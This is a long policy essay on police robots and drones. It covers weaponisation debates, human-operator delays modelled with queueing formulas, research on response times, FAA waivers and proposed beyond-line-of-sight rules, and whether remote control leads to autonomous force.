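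The reply is more convincing for less-lethal force, because a robot with tear gas might save the suspect as well as the officers. Without their robot, the Lubbock police might have sent armed officers into the motel room. Governing reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill against weaponised robots in 2024 because he thought police needed the option to "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force". In The Week's *The rise and regulation of killer police robots*, Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons in war, accepts robots that use tear gas or flash bangs to incapacitate someone. He opposes using them to kill, because he fears that police would come to do so when they did not have to.

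A very broad ban could backfire. In 2016 a police robot in Los Angeles County used a claw to take a gun from an armed suspect, according to Governing. The principles in Stanley forbid using robots to "control" people, which might rule this out. The Policing Project would forbid a robot to touch a person without consent, except in a rescue or to keep someone away from a hazard, but it might allow a robot to touch only the gun. A rule that made police send an officer to get the gun instead would be hard to defend.

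Lubbock is a harder case. Tear gas can injure people, and a heavy robot can crush someone it is supposed to pin. It is also hard to know what would have happened without the robot. Police who have surrounded a man alone in a room can often wait, and an unarmed robot can still show them what he is doing or carry in a phone. A ban would lead to more deaths only where waiting and talking failed and officers had to go in with guns instead.

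Such cases surely exist, but nobody seems to have counted them, or the cases in which police would use an armed robot even though waiting would have worked. Without those numbers, neither side can show that its policy would save more people. The Taser evidence suggests that police are most likely to overuse less-lethal weapons, but those are also the weapons with which a robot is most likely to save a life.

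### Whether remote force is a safe place to stop

Both views oppose autonomous force. Stanley treats it as a separate issue that America is "far from ready to contemplate". EFF says police technology malfunctions all the time and that the manufacturer might invoke trade secrecy to obstruct an investigation. The Policing Project would put autonomous force under the same moratorium as remote force.

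The two sides disagree over whether police can allow remote force while ruling out autonomous force. Someone who only wants humans to make the decisions has no objection in principle to an officer using tear gas through a robot, since she made the choice and can answer for it. EFF and the ACLU think her choice is not much protection if she is far away, in no danger and unlikely to face consequences. Some opponents also fear that remote weapons will lead to autonomous ones, but the argument that police will overuse remote force would apply even if every robot stayed under remote control.

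A ban on armed police robots would also be easier to enforce than a ban on autonomous force alone. Anyone can see whether a robot has a Taser, but to find out whether a person really decided to fire it, an investigator would need the software's records and an account of what the operator saw.

Several proposed laws take this approach. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026) describes a New York City bill that would stop police from using armed robots, or using any robot in a way substantially likely to cause physical injury. The bill is still in committee and makes no exception for remote control. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) urged governments around the world to copy a similar New York City bill from March 2021. Governing reports that a New York state bill would go further and also prohibit unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury",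 which, read literally, could cover almost any heavy machine.

Manufacturers could impose limits themselves, but they disagree about whether they should. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, forbids customers to arm its robots and says it will revoke the licence of anyone who does, according to Stanley. It also supported a Massachusetts bill against weaponised robots, but the bill failed. Skydio's Adam Bry has called it "ultimately misguided" for a company to ban such uses. He was talking about the military, but EFF takes him to mean that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do with its drones. If that is right, Chesterfield's ban on armed drones depends on the county's own policy. But most American police departments have no policies on acceptable uses of drones and robots, EFF analyst Matthew Guariglia told Governing.

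## How much time a human operator costs

The delay from keeping a person in command of a police robot depends mostly on whether that person is free. A pilot already at the screen might need ten seconds to approve a launch, but if every pilot is busy, the wait can easily be 15 minutes. Police would have to let software decide when to launch to save the ten seconds. They need either more pilots or drones that fly themselves to avoid the longer wait.

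### From the call to the scene

A drone response starts with someone explaining what has happened and where. Normally a call-taker types this up before a dispatcher looks for a free car. Some departments shorten this process by letting drone pilots listen to the calls. In Chula Vista, the pilot hears the emergency call live and can often launch before dispatchers have sent any officers, according to the Chula Vista Police Department (2026).

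A person usually decides whether to launch a drone. In Brookhaven, Georgia, the process takes two people. One listens to the call, goes through a mental checklist that includes the type of call and whether a drone could help before officers arrive, and then asks a pilot on a rooftop to launch. In Dallas, pilots read the incoming calls and the dispatchers' notes. They send a drone to nearly every car crash within range, according to Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program*, so they have little to decide when a crash is reported.

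Sterling Heights, Michigan, launches drones in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026), although that may not include the time the pilot takes to decide. At 40 miles an hour, a drone then needs 45 seconds to cover the half mile to the car park behind the shops, and three minutes to reach the edge of the two-mile circle around each Dallas dock. More docks mean shorter flights, and Knoxville, Tennessee, which plans to have 12, expects to reach nearly any part of the city within 90 seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *New semi-autonomous 911 drones will reach nearly all of Knoxville*.

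Once the drone arrives, the pilot has to work out what the camera shows. In 2019, witnesses in Chula Vista reported a man waving what looked like a gun. A drone was overhead in about 90 seconds, and the pilot saw him light a cigarette with the "gun" before officers approached him. Faster reactions would not have helped much, because the pilot had to keep watching until the man used the lighter. The officers on the ground then had to decide what to do about him and do it.

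Departments rarely publish separate times for these stages. They publish how long the drone takes to arrive and how often it gets there before officers. The figures below for Chula Vista come from the city's police, those for Fairfax County from WTOP, those for Brookhaven from the CJTTEC guide, and those for a two-month trial in Fort Worth from Tom's Hardware's *Flock drones with cameras deployed as first responders in some US cities*. Those for Montgomery County, Maryland, come from a trial led by the criminologist Scott Mourtgos of the University of South Carolina, which the university describes in *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*.

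| Programme | Time to arrive | Drone first on scene |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven | 70 seconds on average | 72% |
| Fairfax County | 83 seconds on average | 71% |
| Chula Vista | 97 seconds on average, when the drone arrived first | about 69% |
| Fort Worth | 112 seconds on average | 47% |
| Montgomery County | 4.6 minutes (median) | nearly 74% when police sent both |

Montgomery County looks slow mainly because it measures response time from when the call comes in. Other departments may start counting later. St. Louis, for example, promises a drone within 70 seconds of dispatch, according to Fernández's *Called 911?*. Chula Vista also looks slower by the measure in Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025), which reports that its drones take an average of four to five minutes on emergency calls, compared with six to nine for officers. The drone average is probably that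 long because it includes the time before launch.

Chula Vista's 97-second average also excludes every flight on which an officer arrived before the drone. In July 2024, the city reported that its drones took an average of 93 seconds when they arrived first and 110 seconds across all missions. They had arrived first on 14,830 of just over 20,000 missions, so they must have averaged about 160 seconds on the rest.

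A ten-second approval is about a tenth of Chula Vista's 97 seconds, but less than 4 per cent of Montgomery County's 4.6 minutes. If a drone in Montgomery County flies for about 90 seconds, some three minutes pass before it takes off. Much of that time is probably spent hearing the caller explain and deciding which calls deserve a drone. Software that launched drones automatically might decide faster, but it would still have to wait for the caller to give an address.

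Automatic launch saves the most time when there is no caller to listen to. Police in Miami Beach are testing a system in which an officer asks for backup at a traffic stop and the drone flies to the location her body camera transmits. No pilot has to launch it, but a person still decides that a drone should come.

### Waiting for a free pilot

The delay is much longer when no pilot is available. Suppose a department has two pilots, who can each fly one drone at a time. Six calls an hour arrive at random, and each occupies a pilot for 15 minutes on average. These numbers are hypothetical, but we can use them to compare the effect of faster decisions with the effect of more drones per pilot.

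The usual tool is the Erlang C formula, which the Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out for telephone exchanges. It needs the workload, *a*, and the number of calls that the department can handle at once, *c*. Six calls of a quarter of an hour each make 1.5 hours of work every hour, so *a* is 1.5. With two pilots and one drone each, *c* is 2. The probability that a new call has to wait is

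$$P = \frac{\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}$$

The top line is (1.5² ÷ 2) × (2 ÷ 0.5), which is 4.5. The sum on the bottom line is 1 + 1.5, so the bottom line comes to 7. Dividing 4.5 by 7 gives 0.64, so nearly two calls in three have to wait. The average wait over all calls is

$$W = P \times \frac{15\text{ minutes}}{c-a} = 0.643 \times \frac{15}{0.5} \approx 19\text{ minutes}$$

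The wait is this long even though the pilots are busy only three-quarters of the time, because calls that arrive at random tend to bunch and the pilots are often free when nobody needs them.

If each pilot can run four drones, the department can handle eight calls at once. The same steps with *c* = 8 give an average wait of about a fortieth of a second. The table also shows some smaller changes.

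| Pilots | Calls per pilot at once | Pilot time per call | Calls that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15 minutes | 64% | 19 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 14 minutes 50 seconds | 63% | 18 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 10 minutes | 33% | 3.3 minutes |
| 3 | 1 | 15 minutes | 24% | 2.4 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 15 minutes | 7% | 27 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 15 minutes | 0.02% | almost none |

Taking ten seconds off every call shortens the average wait by just over a minute, because the next call can start sooner. Letting each pilot handle two calls at once shortens it by nearly 19 minutes. Going from two drones per pilot to four shortens it by less than half a minute more. At this call volume, a department could get most of the benefit without asking anyone to watch four drones, which may be more than one person can do well.

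Pilots might not even have to watch two scenes at once. If software flew the drones out and back, a pilot might be busy for ten minutes per call instead of 15. With spare drones in the docks, that change alone would cut the average wait to 3.3 minutes. Software already flies drones back in Las Vegas.

Fifteen minutes per call is a realistic assumption. Drones in Schenectady, New York, fly for an average of 14 minutes per call, according to the National League of Cities' *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026), written by the drone maker Brinc. Skydio describes a one-week trial in which drones flew for 47 hours on 194 calls, or about 14.5 minutes each. Calls in Dallas may take longer. The police chief said that pilots in training cleared three waiting calls in an hour with one drone, according to Police1's *Dallas police, fire departments partner on new emergency drone program*. At 20 minutes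 a call, six calls an hour would take up all of two pilots' time, and under the formula the backlog would grow without limit.

In some ways, real departments would do better than the formula suggests. It assumes that calls vary a lot in length. If they all took exactly 15 minutes, the average wait would be about half as long. It also assumes that pilots take calls in order, but a real pilot would leave a minor car crash for a shooting. And the wait is only for a drone, so officers may arrive in the meantime. But the formula underestimates waits when one pilot flies several drones, because it treats a pilot with four drones as equal to four pilots. If two of the four scenes needed her full attention, one would have to wait.

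Some evidence suggests that capacity matters more than speed. In Montgomery County, response times improved even for calls that got no drone, which Mourtgos takes as a sign that the drones relieved patrol officers of work. Pilots there decided that 19.5 per cent of drone calls did not need an officer. Cincinnati's police department called off officers 21 per cent of the time, for example when a crashed car had already gone. Its chief of staff called this "the biggest return", according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*, which covers a session sponsored by Skydio. Fenley's *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit* reports a figure of about 20 per cent for Fresno, California.

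Drone programmes closed only 7 per cent of their calls without an officer in Fort Worth, but almost a third in Schenectady. Departments that send drones to trivial calls will close more of them this way, so these percentages are a poor way to compare programmes. They also leave out the cost of the pilots. Cincinnati moved officers from patrol to fly its drones, which made some of their colleagues sceptical at first.

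All the large savings in the table are possible with a human approving every launch. Hiring a third pilot requires no new software. The other large savings depend on software that can fly, hover or return while the pilot does something else. Letting software approve launches as well saves perhaps another ten seconds per call, plus about a minute of waiting in the queue when pilots are very busy.

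### Split seconds and lost links

The calculation changes when a robot has to react to something sudden. An operator who steers by camera always sees a slightly old picture, because compressing, sending and displaying the image takes time. She then has to react, and her command has to travel back to the robot.

Human reaction time is usually the longest part of the delay. Green's review of driving studies, *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (2000), found that drivers took about 0.7 seconds to brake when they expected to brake, and about 1.5 seconds when something surprised them. If a drone pilot reacts as fast as those drivers, the picture reaches her a fifth of a second late, and her command takes a twentieth of a second to return, the drone responds after about 0.95 seconds when she expects to act and 1.75 seconds when she is surprised. At 50 miles an hour, it flies 21 metres in the first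 case and 39 metres in the second.

A computer on the drone avoids most of this delay. If it processes 30 images a second and needs three to confirm an obstacle, it can start to turn after a tenth of a second, in which the drone travels about two metres. This speed is a good reason to let software avoid walls while a pilot decides where to go, as it already does in Fairfax County. It is a much weaker reason to let software make decisions about people, because three images would not have been enough to tell the man in Chula Vista from a gunman.

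A remotely driven robot also depends on its connection. In cities, dense wireless networks can interfere with the signal between a drone and its controller, according to the CJTTEC guide. An unarmed drone that loses its link can fly home, and a robot on the ground can stop. Police may lose sight of a suspect, but the failure is fairly safe.

Losing the connection is more dangerous while a robot is using force. An operator might order a robot to pin a man down and then lose the video just as the man starts to choke. If the robot holds on, it may kill him, and if it lets go, he may reach a weapon. Someone has to program one of these responses in advance, so even a remotely controlled robot needs some automatic behaviour for when nobody can control it.

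Radio jamming in Ukraine is a military precedent for the pressure to make robots autonomous, though autonomy is not the only answer to jamming. Both armies jam the radio signals that drones need, often in the last part of the flight, when the pilot most needs the drone's video. Some manufacturers have responded with software that can complete an attack on a target the pilot has already chosen. Others attach the drone to a long optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control to the end.

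American police rarely face jamming. The law bans private use of jammers, and someone who is smashing car windows is unlikely to own one. For most police work, a second network connection would be a more proportionate precaution than a drone that can carry on without its pilot.

### When seconds count

In many confrontations, a robot can respond slowly because, as Sinclair argues, it has no life of its own to protect. If a man with a knife threatens nobody else, a delay of one or two seconds risks little more than damage to the robot.

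In North Carolina, a sheriff's office is testing drones that carry defibrillators to people whose hearts have stopped. Researchers hope to cut the average response time from between six and seven minutes to under four, according to Duke Today's *In a U.S. First, Drones Deliver AEDs in North Carolina County* (2025). In rural areas, help can take 12 minutes. Medical emergencies may be one of the better cases for automatic launch, because a false alarm only wastes a flight. But if a human operator takes ten seconds to approve the launch, that is still a small part of four minutes.

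The hard case is a gunman who is already shooting people. For this, the Texas company Mithril Defense sells Campus Guardian Angel, a system of remotely piloted drones that use less-lethal force. *Texas company creates drones to confront school shooters in seconds* (Penley, 2025) describes how the drones sit in charging boxes inside schools until someone raises the alarm and pilots at a centre in Austin take control. The drones can distract an attacker with lights and sirens, spray pepper gel at him or ram him at 60 miles an hour (The Colorado Sun, 2026).

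The company sells its drones mainly on speed. It says they can reach a gunman in as little as 15 seconds and incapacitate him within 60. Its founder, Justin Marston, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the first 120 seconds are critical "because that's when most of the shooting happens". Eight schools in Florida and Georgia plan to test the system. The first, Deltona High School in Florida, plans to install 39 drones for its 1,700 students, according to *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026). A new school in Colorado has also agreed to try the system.

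These times come from the company, and no independent test seems to have confirmed them. Blad calls the system "yet-unproven". The company has given 25 demonstrations around the country. It also led the drills that The Texas Tribune describes, in which drones flew indoors at up to 50 miles an hour and could knock over a punching dummy. A real attacker, unlike the dummy, could shoot back, hide or run into a crowd. One critic told The Washington Times (2025) that drones cannot get through locked doors and that "A killer can continue to shoot through distractions."

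It also matters whether the company counts its 60 seconds from the start of the attack or from the alarm. If it counts from the alarm, and a teacher needs 30 seconds to realise what is happening and raise it, the attack lasts 90 seconds even if everything then goes to plan. Speeding up the alarm might save more time than speeding up the pilot. Slow reactions were not the main problem in the 2022 massacre at a school in Uvalde, Texas, where Marston has said a drone like his might have saved lives. As Tom's Hardware points out, police there waited more than an hour to confront the gunman.

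Still, a gunman can fire several shots in the few seconds that a pilot may need to find him and decide to attack. If software could do this faster and just as reliably, more people would die if police had to wait for a human decision. Stopping a gunman is the police task with the strongest case for autonomous force.

The company nevertheless relies on human pilots, and their distance adds almost no delay. A signal in an optical fibre covers the roughly 1,600 kilometres between Austin and Deltona in about eight thousandths of a second. Because school shootings are rare, one team can also stand by for many schools, so a pilot should normally be free. The remaining delay is the time a person needs to recognise the attacker. Software would have to do the same job in corridors full of running children, and distinguish the gunman from a plain-clothes officer or a teacher who had taken the gunman's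 weapon. If it made a mistake, it could knock down the person who was stopping the attack.

### Whether faster arrival helps

The best evidence on how response speed affects whether everyday crimes are solved comes from police officers, not drones. In *The Effect of Police Response Time on Crime Clearance Rates*, Blanes i Vidal and Kirchmaier (2018) compared emergency calls in Greater Manchester, England, from neighbouring places on opposite sides of police boundaries, where officers had to travel different distances. A 10 per cent longer response time reduced the chance of solving the crime by 4.7 percentage points. When officers arrived sooner, they were more likely to make an immediate arrest, and victims and witnesses were more likely to name a suspect.

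That result doesn't show that waiting for a drone pilot's approval would cause a loss of nearly five percentage points, even though ten seconds is about 10 per cent of 97. The Manchester officers could question witnesses and arrest people when they arrived, while a drone can only film the suspect and follow him, which may help officers catch him later. The study also measured differences in journeys that took minutes, and 10 per cent of a ten-minute journey is a minute.

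Speed also seems to prevent injuries. DeAngelo, Toger and Weisburd (2023), in *Police Response Time and Injury Outcomes*, studied same-priority calls about violent disturbances. To isolate the effect of speed, they used the number of police cars that happened to be nearby when each call came in. Slower responses made injuries more likely, especially for women, which suggests that officers who arrive quickly interrupt domestic violence. A drone would probably prevent fewer injuries, because much domestic violence happens indoors, out of its view, and an officer has to be there to separate two people.

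Controlled evidence on drones is only beginning to appear. The University of South Carolina calls Mourtgos's trial the world's first randomised test of DFR. In its first phase, from December 2025 to April 2026, Montgomery County's drones made 652 flights. They arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrol officers, and almost half arrived before the department had dispatched an officer. Much of the delay in ordinary policing therefore comes before anyone starts driving.

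Later results from Montgomery County and Philadelphia are more modest. Fernández reports that drones helped most with "Priority 2" calls, such as vandalism in progress, which would include the man smashing car windows. They reached these calls about two minutes faster than the typical response. In the first phase, the gap between drones and patrol was nearly eight minutes. The later gain may be smaller because it covers a different mix of calls and a second city. The researchers also warned that they could not tell whether faster arrival justified the expense, the organisational effort and the loss of privacy.

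Faster arrival has not clearly led to more solved crimes either. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026) compared crimes for which San Francisco police often used drones (robbery, assault and burglary) with crimes for which they rarely or never did. After police began using drones, the average annual improvement in the share of crimes solved was 0.6 percentage points larger than before in the first group and 5.9 points larger in the second.

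Nearly all of the difference comes from arson, where the share of solved cases rose from 9.2 to 27.1 per cent. Without arson, the comparison group's improvement would have been 0.9 points smaller, and the crimes with many drone flights would have come out ahead. Maftah notes that arson figures are volatile and says that the comparison cannot establish cause and effect. The result depends too much on arson to support a conclusion in either direction.

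San Francisco's police have since planned a better test, described in *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026). For suitable low-priority calls in one district, pilots were to flip a coin to decide whether to send a drone. The trial also includes a second district without drones for comparison, because drones may free officers for other calls in their own district. The pilots flip the coins themselves, so a pilot who badly wants to send a drone could ignore the result.

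The planned outcomes include how long callers wait, how long calls take and how they end, with officer safety as a secondary measure. But random assignment determines only whether a drone is sent, and a pilot is involved either way. To measure how much time the pilot's decision adds, a department would have to randomly assign some calls to automatic launch and others to a pilot's approval, then count the seconds saved and the unnecessary flights.

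## Whether remote control leads to autonomy

American police drones have become much more autonomous in how they fly, and somewhat more autonomous in how they launch. No police force is known to have let a machine decide by itself to use force. According to the slippery-slope argument, one eventually will, because each decision that police hand to software makes it easier to hand over the next. The record since 2020 supports this argument for flight. But attempts to arm police robots have mostly failed, and even the ones that went furthest would have left the decision to use force to a person.

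### The slippery slope

Marijan's *Allowing Killer Robots for Law Enforcement Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2023) appeared less than a month after San Francisco withdrew its police department's permission to kill with robots. Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, accepted that police robots, including those San Francisco had considered, were still remotely controlled. But she thought advances in AI would probably make them more autonomous, and she doubted that police would limit armed robots to extreme emergencies for long. She wanted governments to set limits, since manufacturers who opposed arming their robots could "only do so much".

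Her two predictions are separate, because police can use a machine more widely without making it more autonomous. Marijan's example is the Predator B, a drone developed for the military, which the US border agency flew over protests in Minneapolis. The aircraft was unarmed, and a crew on the ground still flew it. Reason, a libertarian magazine, draws a similar lesson from SWAT teams, whose use also expanded while people went on making the decisions. American police created these heavily armed units a little over 50 years ago, chiefly for hostage situations, barricades and violent riots, and now often use them to search homes for drugs.

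To get from remote control to autonomous force, the argument needs four claims:

- Each transfer of a decision from a person to software is small.
- Police can justify it by speed or cost.
- It makes the next transfer easier.
- Nothing stops the series before it reaches force.

The slippery-slope argument depends on each transfer of control making the next one easier. Otherwise, people could judge each transfer separately. An approval could set a legal precedent, residents could get used to drones overhead, or a department could come to depend on automation. For example, a department that buys 40 docks because one pilot can supervise four drones cannot return to one pilot per drone without hiring more people or leaving drones in their docks when calls overlap.

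### Fewer people per flight

Under the FAA's ordinary rules, someone has to keep a drone in sight. Police need a waiver to fly one out of sight, and since 2020 these waivers have gradually reduced the number of people involved in a flight. The table uses dates from Player and Stoltz, whose employer, Skydio, helped obtain most of the approvals.

| Date | Approval | What became unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
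| 2020 | Chula Vista police may fly low and out of sight in emergencies | Observers watching the sky on emergency flights |
| 2021 | BNSF Railway may operate docked drones remotely across the country | A crew at the launch site |
| 2024 | Police in New York, Las Vegas and Oklahoma City may run DFR programmes without observers | Observers on everyday calls |
| September 2025 | A Las Vegas police pilot may fly up to four drones | A pilot for each drone |
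| March 2026 | Twelve more agencies get the same permission through a streamlined process | Some of the work of applying |

These approvals clearly served as models. More than 600 agencies obtained a waiver like Chula Vista's before the FAA retired it in 2024, and over 1,100 now hold a newer waiver for remote flights up to 200 feet. Stoltz, in *FAA Issues Revolutionary Approval to NYPD*, called New York's permission to fly without observers a "blueprint" for other police. DroneXL (2026), a news site that welcomes the trend, writes that "Each approval becomes the reference point for the next one," which is how a critic would describe a slippery slope.

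However, the FAA is doing this on purpose. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) describes a "crawl-walk-run approach", in which small early operations provide the data for larger ones. It calls the present stage a step "on the way to ubiquitous drone usage". This is a reasonable way to learn whether flights are safe, and a regulator that allows four drones per pilot after years of experience with one is still in control.

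But the data are about aviation. At a conference in March 2026, John Meehan of the FAA said a department had to show that going from one aircraft to three would not make a mid-air collision or an injury on the ground more likely, according to Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. He also wanted evidence that the pilot could still communicate and keep track of events as her workload rose. These are the right requirements for an aviation regulator, but a department could meet them all without anyone asking whether the police should be watching more people, or whether a pilot with four drones can judge fairly what each person on her screen is doing. A city council could ask, but the FAA can grant a waiver without a council vote.

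Meehan said that the FAA still reviewed, case by case, police requests to fly several drones at once, and typically limited them to about four per pilot, depending on the software and the mission. He complained that departments often "transfer the risk" from officers to bystanders while claiming to want a waiver for safety. This caution is hard to reconcile with the streamlined process that Skydio announced the same month. Perhaps the FAA has standardized the application but not the review. Outsiders cannot easily check because, according to DroneXL, nobody published the conditions of the individual waivers with the announcement.

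The limit may not stay at four either. Sunflower Labs, a private security company, has permission for one pilot to fly six drones, according to Design & Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. Each drone can fly for up to eight hours a day, so a post that keeps six in the air around the clock could cover 18 drones. A guard drone that patrols the same property every night is an easier case than a police drone on its way to a burglary, but police departments that want more drones per pilot now have an example to cite.

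The FAA has also gained more freedom to approve drone flights. In April 2026 it explained how it would use Section 927, a power from Congress to waive any of its regulations for certain drone flights. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* (2026) says that applicants must still make a safety case but no longer have to show that the public as a whole would benefit. First-responder missions are listed as a suitable use, but only as "infrequent operations", a term that would not cover the thousands of flights a year in Las Vegas. A department might instead qualify by proposing something new, since meeting one of the FAA's criteria may be enough.

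### From pilot to flight coordinator

In August 2025 the FAA proposed general rules for drone flight beyond visual line of sight, known as Part 108, to replace many of the individual waivers. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two jobs that would replace the traditional pilot. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need an FAA pilot's certificate. According to Pilot Institute, a drone training school, coordinators would need at least five hours of supervised experience with the model of drone they oversee.

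The controls would also change, with coordinators giving the aircraft high-level commands and software carrying them out. On the call behind the shops, a coordinator might select the car park on a map and later order the drone home, but she would not steer it. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA's explanation that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease".

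Many drone operators dislike the proposed simplified controls. *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the public comments, reports warnings that the controls would effectively rule out manual flight. Commenters said this would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and halt operations that depend on skilled pilots.

Their objection matters for the slippery slope because manual control helped to justify the previous step. Skydio presents the option to take over any drone with one click as a reason a pilot can safely supervise four. If the FAA approves that arrangement partly because the pilot can take the controls, and later approves one in which she cannot, it will have removed a safeguard that supported the first approval. That could still be the right decision, since software may fly better than a pilot who suddenly has to take over a drone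 she was not watching. But the FAA would need to show separately that manual control is unnecessary, because a good record with it available does not prove this.

Part 108 would also move responsibility from the person at the controls to the organisation. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, explains that the organisation could not assign a coordinator more aircraft than she could safely manage, in an emergency as well as on a normal day. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, says this better reflects how companies actually run drone programmes. It is also fairer to the coordinator, who should not carry the blame for a route that software chose. But it gives the department another reason to think of her as a monitor instead of a pilot. (What the change would mean for someone the drone injures is a separate problem.)

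It is not clear how much of this would apply to police. The proposal counts public safety flights as "civic interest" flights, for which an operator with a government contract could get a permit for up to 25 aircraft. Pilot Institute says this permit is not meant to replace the authorisations that public agencies already hold. Nilsson likewise says the new rules would not cover operators flying under Part 91, the rules behind those 1,100 police and public safety waivers. But she expects existing waivers to expire eventually and their holders to move to Part 108. If she is right, police could eventually lose their pilots without any further public argument about policing.

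For some departments, Part 108 would be a step back from autonomy. Current police waivers can cover the whole country without limiting the size of the fleet. Zoldi's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports industry complaints that the proposal would restrict both area and fleet size, and in some circumstances return to one supervisor per drone. Las Vegas has 38 docked drones, so if the ordinary permit's limit of 25 counts every aircraft, the department could not operate its present fleet under that permit. It would have to apply for a certificate, with closer FAA oversight, or stay outside Part 108. Such restrictions might make a slide from remote control to autonomy less likely, though the industry is lobbying to remove them.

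The FAA had not published the final rules by 3 December 2026. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rules had been under White House regulatory review since 10 July and that the FAA's legal deadline was 7 December. The FAA had received more than 3,000 comments on the proposal, so the final rules may well differ from it on manual control or police fleets.

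### Who decides to launch

The way police launch drones has changed less than the way they fly them. In Las Vegas, Dallas and Brookhaven, a person still decides to send the drone, usually after reading or hearing the emergency call. Software has had more effect on what prompts that decision than on who makes it.

Gunshot detectors are an example. A supplier places microphones around a neighbourhood, and software picks out bangs that resemble gunfire and locates each one by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. Police in New York and elsewhere send drones in response to these alerts, so a drone may be on its way before anyone has phoned for help.

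Official descriptions leave the launch to a person. The FAA's *Eyes in the Sky — for Safety* says that licensed pilots deploy first-responder drones to crimes, fires, accidents and reports of missing people, though there could be exceptions to this general statement. The phrase "automatic launch" is ambiguous, because a company may use it for a drone that takes off by itself or for a prompt on a pilot's screen with the location already filled in. The Miami Beach test comes close to the first meaning, though an officer still has to ask for the drone.

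A person can still approve a police robot's actions while deciding very little. Suppose a department's policy is to send a drone to every gunshot alert, and a pilot approves all 500 alerts in a year, taking ten seconds each time. Police could reasonably ask why they still need her approval. If 100 of the alerts were fireworks that she could have recognised from a nearby camera, perhaps she should have approved fewer. But if she had no information beyond the alert itself, she was not really making a decision, and letting the software launch the drone would change little.

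The slippery slope from remote control to autonomy is most plausible here, because the department's policy already leaves the pilot nothing to judge. Nobody has to argue that machines should replace human judgement. An unnecessary flight also does little harm, since it only uses some battery life and takes away some privacy.

### Weapons

The record on weapons is longer and much less one-directional. In 2015 North Dakota passed a law that banned lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones. The original bill would have banned both, but legislators narrowed it after police lobbied them. A North Dakota sheriff could have flown a drone with a Taser at any time in the past eleven years without breaking that law, but none seems to have done so. Police apparently had little use for the exception, which suggests that permission does not inevitably lead to use.

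Other states, such as Virginia, forbid police to deploy weaponised drones at all. Chesterfield County's promise not to arm its drones is therefore backed by state law as well as the county's own policy.

North Dakota may have been quiet partly because there was no obvious product to buy. In June 2022, days after the Uvalde school massacre, the Taser's maker, Axon, announced plans for one, a Taser drone that a remote operator could use to stop a gunman. Axon's AI ethics board, a group of outside advisers, had already recommended against even a small police trial. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project. Because a human would still have controlled the weapon, the advisers resigned over remote force rather than autonomy.

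San Francisco's dispute followed five months later and began with AB 481, a California law meant to make police more open. It requires police to list their military-style equipment and propose rules for its use, which elected officials must approve or reject after a public hearing. San Francisco's police already owned robots, so they had to propose a policy for them. David Chiu told Fortune (2022) that he "certainly didn't contemplate" killer robots when he wrote the law as a state legislator.

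On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police kill with ground robots. CNAS's *How 'Killer Robots' Can Help Us Learn from Mistakes* (2023) quotes the conditions that someone's life be in imminent danger and that officers be unable to subdue the threat after trying other kinds of force or de-escalation. Only a handful of senior police officials could have approved such force, according to The Week. These limits were fairly tight, but they did not satisfy the public. Fortune (2022) reported that three supervisors joined dozens of protesters outside City Hall, some with signs reading "We all saw that movie… No Killer Robots". A week after the first vote, the board unanimously banned lethal force by robots.

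That September, police across the bay in Oakland had discussed a robot armed with a shotgun. They dropped the idea after a public outcry, according to The Appeal.

Some observers think AB 481 makes militarised policing seem normal, presumably because a vote to approve equipment gives it official backing. *Lessons from San Francisco's killer robot debate*, published by AFSC, a Quaker peace organisation, replies that police had already been militarising for decades and that people need to know about it before they can oppose it. San Francisco's experience supports this, because without the law the city would probably not have had its debate in 2022, and its police could still have improvised in an emergency, as Dallas police did in 2016.

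San Francisco is also a small test of whether automated flight leads to armed robots. In March 2026, more than three years after the city refused lethal robots, its police were among the twelve agencies that gained permission for one pilot to fly four drones. The two decisions have so far been independent, but a few months is too short to be sure that one will not affect the other.

### Refusals that may not last

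A city's refusal to use a police robot can be temporary. According to The Week's *Are killer robots now legal in San Francisco?*, New York's police ended a $94,000 contract for a Boston Dynamics robot dog early after the public received it poorly. The city brought the robot dog back in 2023. It was unarmed both times, so its return shows only that opposition to a police robot can fade. In San Francisco, The Rutherford Institute has urged the Police Commission to reject a "renewed push" for armed robots. The statement is undated and comes from a campaign group, but its supporters evidently did not think one vote had settled the matter.

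Axon's idea has also returned as Campus Guardian Angel, the remotely piloted system for stopping school gunmen. This is the clearest movement towards armed drones in 2025 and 2026. It supports Marijan's warning that weapons will be put to new uses, but not the claim that remote control leads to autonomy, because a pilot in Austin would still decide whether to attack.

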